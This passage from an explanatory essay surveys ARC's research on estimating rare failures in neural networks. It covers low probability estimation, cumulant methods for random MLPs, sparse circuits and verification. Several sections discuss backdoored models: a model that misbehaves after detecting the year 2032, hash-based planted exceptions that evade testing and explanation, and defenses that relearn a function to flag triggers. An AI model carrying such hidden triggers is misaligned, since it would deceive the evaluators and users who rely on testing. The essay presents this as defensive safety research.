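However, the leftover terms in those networks weren't really random. Gross pointed out in a comment that the true error in the attention scores was about four standard deviations worse than random terms would be expected to produce, which would happen by chance about once in 30,000 cases.

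Gross also described very preliminary results from modular addition. When researchers replaced the supposed noise with random numbers, the results got worse about as steeply as proved bounds do when proofs get shorter. Gross took this to mean that explanations rarely leave a remainder that is structureless but can't be proved harmless. If that is typical, many loose proofs are loose because the explanation leaves something out, and a heuristic estimate based on the same explanation would be wrong too.

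### Failures too rare to sample

Even if the presumption can't rule out every failure, it may give a good estimate of how rare failures are. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton named this problem low probability estimation in a 2025 paper. The task is to estimate the probability of some output, over a precisely specified distribution of inputs, when that probability is too small to measure by sampling. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this work, Hilton (2025) argues that rare failures matter because a change in the inputs can make them common. One example from the talk is a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

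Wu and Hilton tested two kinds of methods for estimating the probability of a rare event in transformers with one to four layers. The event was that the model's top prediction was a particular token. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the event, draws them more often than usual, and gives each hit less weight to compensate. If the search makes an input 1,000 times as likely, each hit on it counts as a thousandth of a hit. Activation extrapolation fits a probability distribution to the model's internal numbers and extends it to values that no sample reached. Both did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best, but it has to find inputs that cause the failure, which may be impossible if someone has hidden the trigger well.

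ARC's *Competing with sampling*, a 2025 post, shows how much an explanation could help. Suppose a detector reports a catastrophe only when a model's output has three properties, each with a probability of one in a million. If the properties are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10^−18. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million samples, while observing a catastrophe would take about 10^18.

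The estimate is valid only if the three properties are independent. If the same inputs tend to produce all three, the true probability could be as high as 10^−6, a trillion times the estimate. Even if 10^−18 is correct, it is an average-case claim. If every ten-token prompt were equally likely, about 10^29 of them would still lead to a catastrophe.

ARC wants these estimates mainly to use them in training. Ordinary training can't penalize a failure that never appears in a sample. If an estimate of the failure probability is a smooth function of the weights, training can reduce the estimate directly, and the network might learn to avoid such a failure.

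### At least as good as sampling

In 2025, ARC adopted random sampling as the standard to beat. Averaging N random runs of a network gives an expected squared error of

variance of the output / N.

ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that every network has an explanation, about as long as its list of weights, that would let an algorithm do at least as well as sampling with the same amount of computation. Under ARC's rules, the algorithm also can't assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones.

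To show why this might be possible, ARC describes a circuit with 100 input bits that outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, where a simple estimate would give 50%. Detecting the difference by sampling takes about 10,000 runs. The difference might arise because different parts of the circuit reuse the same inputs, which an explanation could describe. It might also arise because only the first ten bits matter, and 49% of their 1,024 combinations happen to give 1. In that case, the explanation would specify which bits matter, and the algorithm would try all 1,024 combinations.

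An explanation could contain nothing but the answer. ARC rules this out by requiring a single explanation to work for randomly chosen questions about the network. The explanation doesn't have to make sense to a person, though, and the algorithm doesn't have to check that it is true.

ARC drops the requirement that explanations be checkable because a training process might try many networks and keep one that is unusual by pure luck. A program that watched the training could report this but couldn't give a short proof of it. ARC estimates that requiring checkable explanations would increase the allowed computation by a factor equal to the number of parameters, and doesn't expect that to be practical. The scheme therefore lacks the fourth premise of a certificate, that the checker takes nothing on trust. Its accuracy would depend on the program that writes the explanations, which under ARC's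 scheme needs to be accurate only on average over training runs.

### Random networks

ARC has met this standard for one class of networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that estimates the average output of an MLP with random weights when each input coordinate is drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The algorithm receives the weights of one particular network and never runs it on an input.

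Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are independent standard normal inputs. The sum inside the ReLU is then normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation √(3² + 4²) = 5. The neuron's average output is this standard deviation divided by √(2π), or about 1.99. An estimate from ten thousand random samples would typically be off by about 0.03.

After the first layer, the values no longer follow a bell curve exactly. The algorithm describes them by their cumulants, which are the averages, variances and covariances, plus higher-order numbers that measure departures from a bell curve. It calculates each layer's cumulants from the previous layer's, up to a chosen order. This works well in wide random networks because each neuron adds up many small, nearly independent contributions, which keeps the departures small.

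For a fixed number of layers and a small enough error, the method needs less computation than sampling by a factor proportional to the width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions. The guarantee is an average over random weights, so the estimate for a particular network could be far off. In experiments with ReLU networks of width 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the versions that tracked cumulants up to the fourth order did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, and the current code often takes longer to run than sampling.

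The advantage was greater for rare events. The researchers estimated how often a neuron's value exceeds 3, using about as much computation as 5,695 random runs. With that many runs, sampling is useless for probabilities well below 1 in 5,695. The new method's error was under 30% for probabilities 100 times smaller than that, and it beat all the alternatives until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1 in 5,695.

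This is impressive, but an unusually high value in a random network is a convenient kind of rare event because it lies in the tail of a smooth distribution, so its probability follows from the distribution's overall shape. A planted trigger can leave that shape unchanged.

Wu and colleagues also tested training without samples by training a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, using only estimates of the error. This worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest this may be because the method has good guarantees only for random networks, and the smaller network stops being random as it learns.

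### Trained networks

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares this result to the first step of a proof by induction, since every network starts with random weights. The next step would be a rule for updating the explanation each time training changes the weights. The current algorithm drops the higher-order cumulants, but some of these may be large in a trained network, and the explanation would have to identify the large ones. One idea is to treat the weights as a structured part that training selected plus a random part.

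ARC's tiny trained networks show how hard this could be. For the ten-parameter network, ARC used a few operations to get an estimate that sampling would need tens of thousands of samples to match. For the 32-parameter network, ARC roughly matched sampling. The 432-parameter network finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. ARC worked out approximately what 5 of its 16 neurons do. For example, one keeps a running maximum, and others hold the maximum with one number left out. Researchers used this idea to hand-build a larger network that is 99% accurate.

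But they couldn't match most of the trained neurons to the handmade ones, and they didn't account for the errors in their approximations. As a result, they couldn't turn what they understood into a good estimate of the network's accuracy. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to match sampling on this network, which is tiny compared with language models.

Even random networks are still an unsolved problem. ARC has started a contest, with at least $100,000 in prizes, to improve on its algorithms for them. AIcrowd, which runs the contest with ARC, notes that the current methods break down as networks get deeper and calls the problem of trained networks "remarkably hard".

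Another obstacle is that some of a network's behavior has no explanation inside the network. Matolcsi (2025), in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, gives the example of a language model that continues "Barack" with "Obama". The reason for this pairing lies in the training text, so an explanation of the network has to accept the pairing as a brute fact. Matolcsi worries that an explanation could also accept "the model behaves well when asked" as a brute fact, when that is what a safety researcher needs to explain.

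A researcher who had returned to ARC replied in 2026 that the organization now accepts brute facts only about data from the outside world. It aims to explain everything that is purely computational, such as how much less often a chess program wins after losing its queen. The researcher also argued that explanations should use the simplest facts available, and that the statement "the model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself. This position is clearer than ARC's earlier one, but ARC has not yet tested it on a network trained on real text.

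In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) divides the program into two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation for a trained network isn't much harder than training it, which he gives less than even odds. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes the work of ARC's researchers obsolete.

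### A single planted exception

Even a perfect estimate of an average can miss the one input that matters. Suppose a circuit takes 128 bits, computes a 256-bit cryptographic hash of them, and outputs TRUE unless the hash equals one particular value v. A hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody knows a better way to find an input with a given hash than trying inputs one by one. The circuit will therefore output TRUE in every test anyone could feasibly run.

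If we treat the hash as random, each input gives v with probability 2^−256. Over all 2^128 inputs, the expected number of exceptions is 2^−128, or about 3 × 10^−39. By the union bound, the circuit is then almost certainly TRUE on every input.

If someone picked v at random, the claim that the circuit outputs TRUE on every input is almost certainly correct. But if someone instead picked a secret input and used its hash as v, the circuit outputs FALSE on that input. The two circuits differ only in the value of v, which looks random in both. The estimate of the average is very accurate either way, since at most a handful of inputs could be exceptions. But the presumption supports the claim about every input equally strongly for both circuits, even though the claim is false for the second.

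Anyone who knows the secret input can correct the estimate by revealing it. The presumption is open to revision, as ARC intends, but this helps only if someone can find a reason to revise it. Some planted exceptions are provably hard to detect under standard cryptographic assumptions.

ARC hopes to avoid this problem by watching the network during training and recording structure as it appears. In the example, an observer who saw someone compute v from the secret input would know about the exception. This could work for a developer who controls the whole training process, but it would not help an auditor who receives only the finished weights.

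### What the no-coincidence conjecture would give

ARC hopes more broadly that surprising behavior always has a reason. Its computational no-coincidence conjecture applies this idea to reversible circuits. If a circuit has a certain property that random circuits almost never have, the conjecture is that an explanation can lead a fast verifier to accept that the circuit has it.

However, the verifier in the conjecture may accept a few circuits that lack the property. It only has to accept every circuit that has the property, given the right explanation, and reject 99% of random circuits whatever explanation comes with them. ARC allows these errors because a verifier without them would settle a famous question in complexity theory in a way that few researchers expect. So even if the conjecture is true, a circuit could pass the check and still have an exception.

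The hash circuit is also outside the conjecture's scope. If v is random, we expect no exceptions, so finding none would not be a coincidence that needs explaining. The conjecture applies when a network avoids a failure that we would expect by default. With a rare planted failure, the failure itself needs explaining, but nobody has observed it.

Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) proposed a version for neural networks. They showed that wide random networks give nearly independent outputs on different inputs if the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero over normally distributed inputs. The ordinary ReLU doesn't meet this condition, but a ReLU shifted down by the right constant does. Such networks could replace the random circuits. Nobody has proved either version, and ARC says it doesn't yet fully understand a single nontrivial case in which structure makes a simple estimate fail. It adds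 that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

### Catching a trigger when it arrives

A defender may only need to recognize a hidden exception when it appears as an input, without having to find it in advance. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (ARC, 2024) studies a formal version of this problem. An attacker changes a function's output on a randomly chosen trigger while leaving the function almost unchanged everywhere else. The defender receives the altered function and one input, and has to say whether that input is the trigger.

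One defense is to learn the function again from its outputs on random inputs. These examples almost certainly leave out the trigger, so the new copy won't have the planted behavior. The defender flags any input on which the copy and the original give different outputs. ARC proves that this defense is possible for any class of functions that is efficiently learnable from examples. Decision trees of moderate size are easier to defend than to learn.

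The result depends on the trigger being random. An attacker who could choose it freely might pick an input that the relearned copy is likely to get wrong anyway. The defense also has a small chance of missing the trigger, and it checks only one input at a time, so it does not certify that the function has no trigger. Like self-correction, it makes a system safer to use without establishing what the original network does on every input. ARC also shows that, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defense exists for large circuits in general.

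### Detail that fades

Physicists use renormalization to decide which details of a system they can ignore. They average over the finest details, describe what is left in coarser terms, and repeat. With each step, some of the numbers in the description grow and others shrink. Physicists call the shrinking ones irrelevant because they have little effect on large-scale behavior.

Greenspan and colleagues propose to look for the same pattern in neural networks. They hope to find what they call a separation of scales, where at some scale the fine detail that an explanation leaves out no longer matters. Sparse autoencoders already suggest that networks have something like scales. For example, a single feature for scientists in a small dictionary may split into separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer in a larger dictionary.

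In the error formula for crosscoders, when each layer doubled the error and added 0.1, the error reached 102 after ten layers. If each layer halved the error instead and still added 0.1, the error would never exceed 0.2, however many layers there were. Proving a separation of scales, in which the discarded detail shrinks from layer to layer, would therefore solve the problem of compounding errors.

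This is still a largely open research agenda. Particles in physics have a natural ordering by distance or energy, but nobody knows the right ordering for the parts of a language model. Greenspan and colleagues suggest several candidates, including the length of context that a feature depends on, and expect the answer to combine more than one. They don't claim that networks are strictly renormalizable, and they hope for "guarantees—or at least diagnostics".

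A diagnostic that works on typical inputs would still not guarantee worst-case behavior, because the shrinking has to occur on every input in the domain, including any that a developer or attacker has made special. A hash function is the extreme counterexample, since changing one bit of its input changes about half the bits of its output. A network that computed a hash internally would have no level at which the fine detail stopped mattering.

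### Training the remainder away

A developer who can choose the network can try to leave less of it unexplained. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with most weights forced to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections to trace.

They then looked for the smallest part of each model, or circuit, that could do a simple task, such as closing a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar overall performance. In some cases they could follow the whole computation by hand. One circuit estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging over the text so far. The researchers correctly predicted that a longer text would dilute this average and cause mistakes.

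Having fewer connections can make a network easier to prove things about, as well as easier to explain. In the example with 10,000 terms of size 0.001, the typical sum is 0.1 and the worst case is 10. A hundred terms of size 0.01 also have a typical sum of 0.1, but their worst case is only 1. In general, the worst case of n terms of equal size is √n times the typical sum. So when the remainder has fewer terms, a proof that assumes they all have the same sign gives a bound closer to the typical sum.

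But Gao and colleagues didn't prove such bounds. They tested their circuits by mean ablation and measured the average loss on each task, so a circuit could still differ from the full model on unusual inputs. Sparse models are also less capable than ordinary ones of the same size. Making the models larger reduced this disadvantage, but they had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

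Training can also aim to reduce the bound itself. Ladner and Althoff did this with an autoencoder, but the bound was still too large to be useful.

A developer can also make the remainder random on purpose. Suppose the remainder on each input is a weighted sum of known quantities, and the developer replaces the sign of every weight with a fresh coin flip. The figure e^−50 is then a real probability over the coin flips, and no presumption is needed because the developer knows how the signs were chosen. In the example with 64^4 inputs, the union bound proves that the new network is correct on all of them except with a probability of about 2 × 10^−13.

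This is simplest when the remainder is in a single layer. If the random part feeds into later layers, the calculation gets harder because the errors are no longer a simple sum. The theorem also covers only the new network. If the leftover weights were useful, as Gross's comment suggests they sometimes are, replacing them will reduce accuracy, which would at least show that the explanation was incomplete.

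### Whether proof is really out of reach

Researchers who build verifiers can reply that ARC has given up on proof too early, because verifiers keep improving. Researchers have already certified claims about image classifiers with 138 million and even two billion parameters.

These results show that size alone doesn't make it impossible to prove claims about a network. But the claims cover only small changes to particular images, and the best tool in the 2026 competition left many claims about tiny transformers undecided. None of these results is close to a proof that a language model behaves acceptably on every prompt.

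The two sides are partly talking about different networks. ARC's argument concerns networks produced by ordinary training, with a large remainder that nobody designed. The best results in verification come from small regions or from networks that developers built or trained to be verifiable. ARC may be right about ordinary networks, and developers may still be able to get useful proofs by switching to verifiable ones, if they can accept the loss in capability.

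Proofs about ordinary networks also may not have to be as long as ARC fears. In the example with 10,000 terms, a proof only has to show that, on every input, at least 4,501 of the terms raise the lead, because the terms together can then lower it by less than 1. It doesn't have to show that the signs are random. If they were, about 5,000 terms would raise the lead on a typical input. Such a proof would certify every prompt of any length, whereas the union bound already fails at five tokens.
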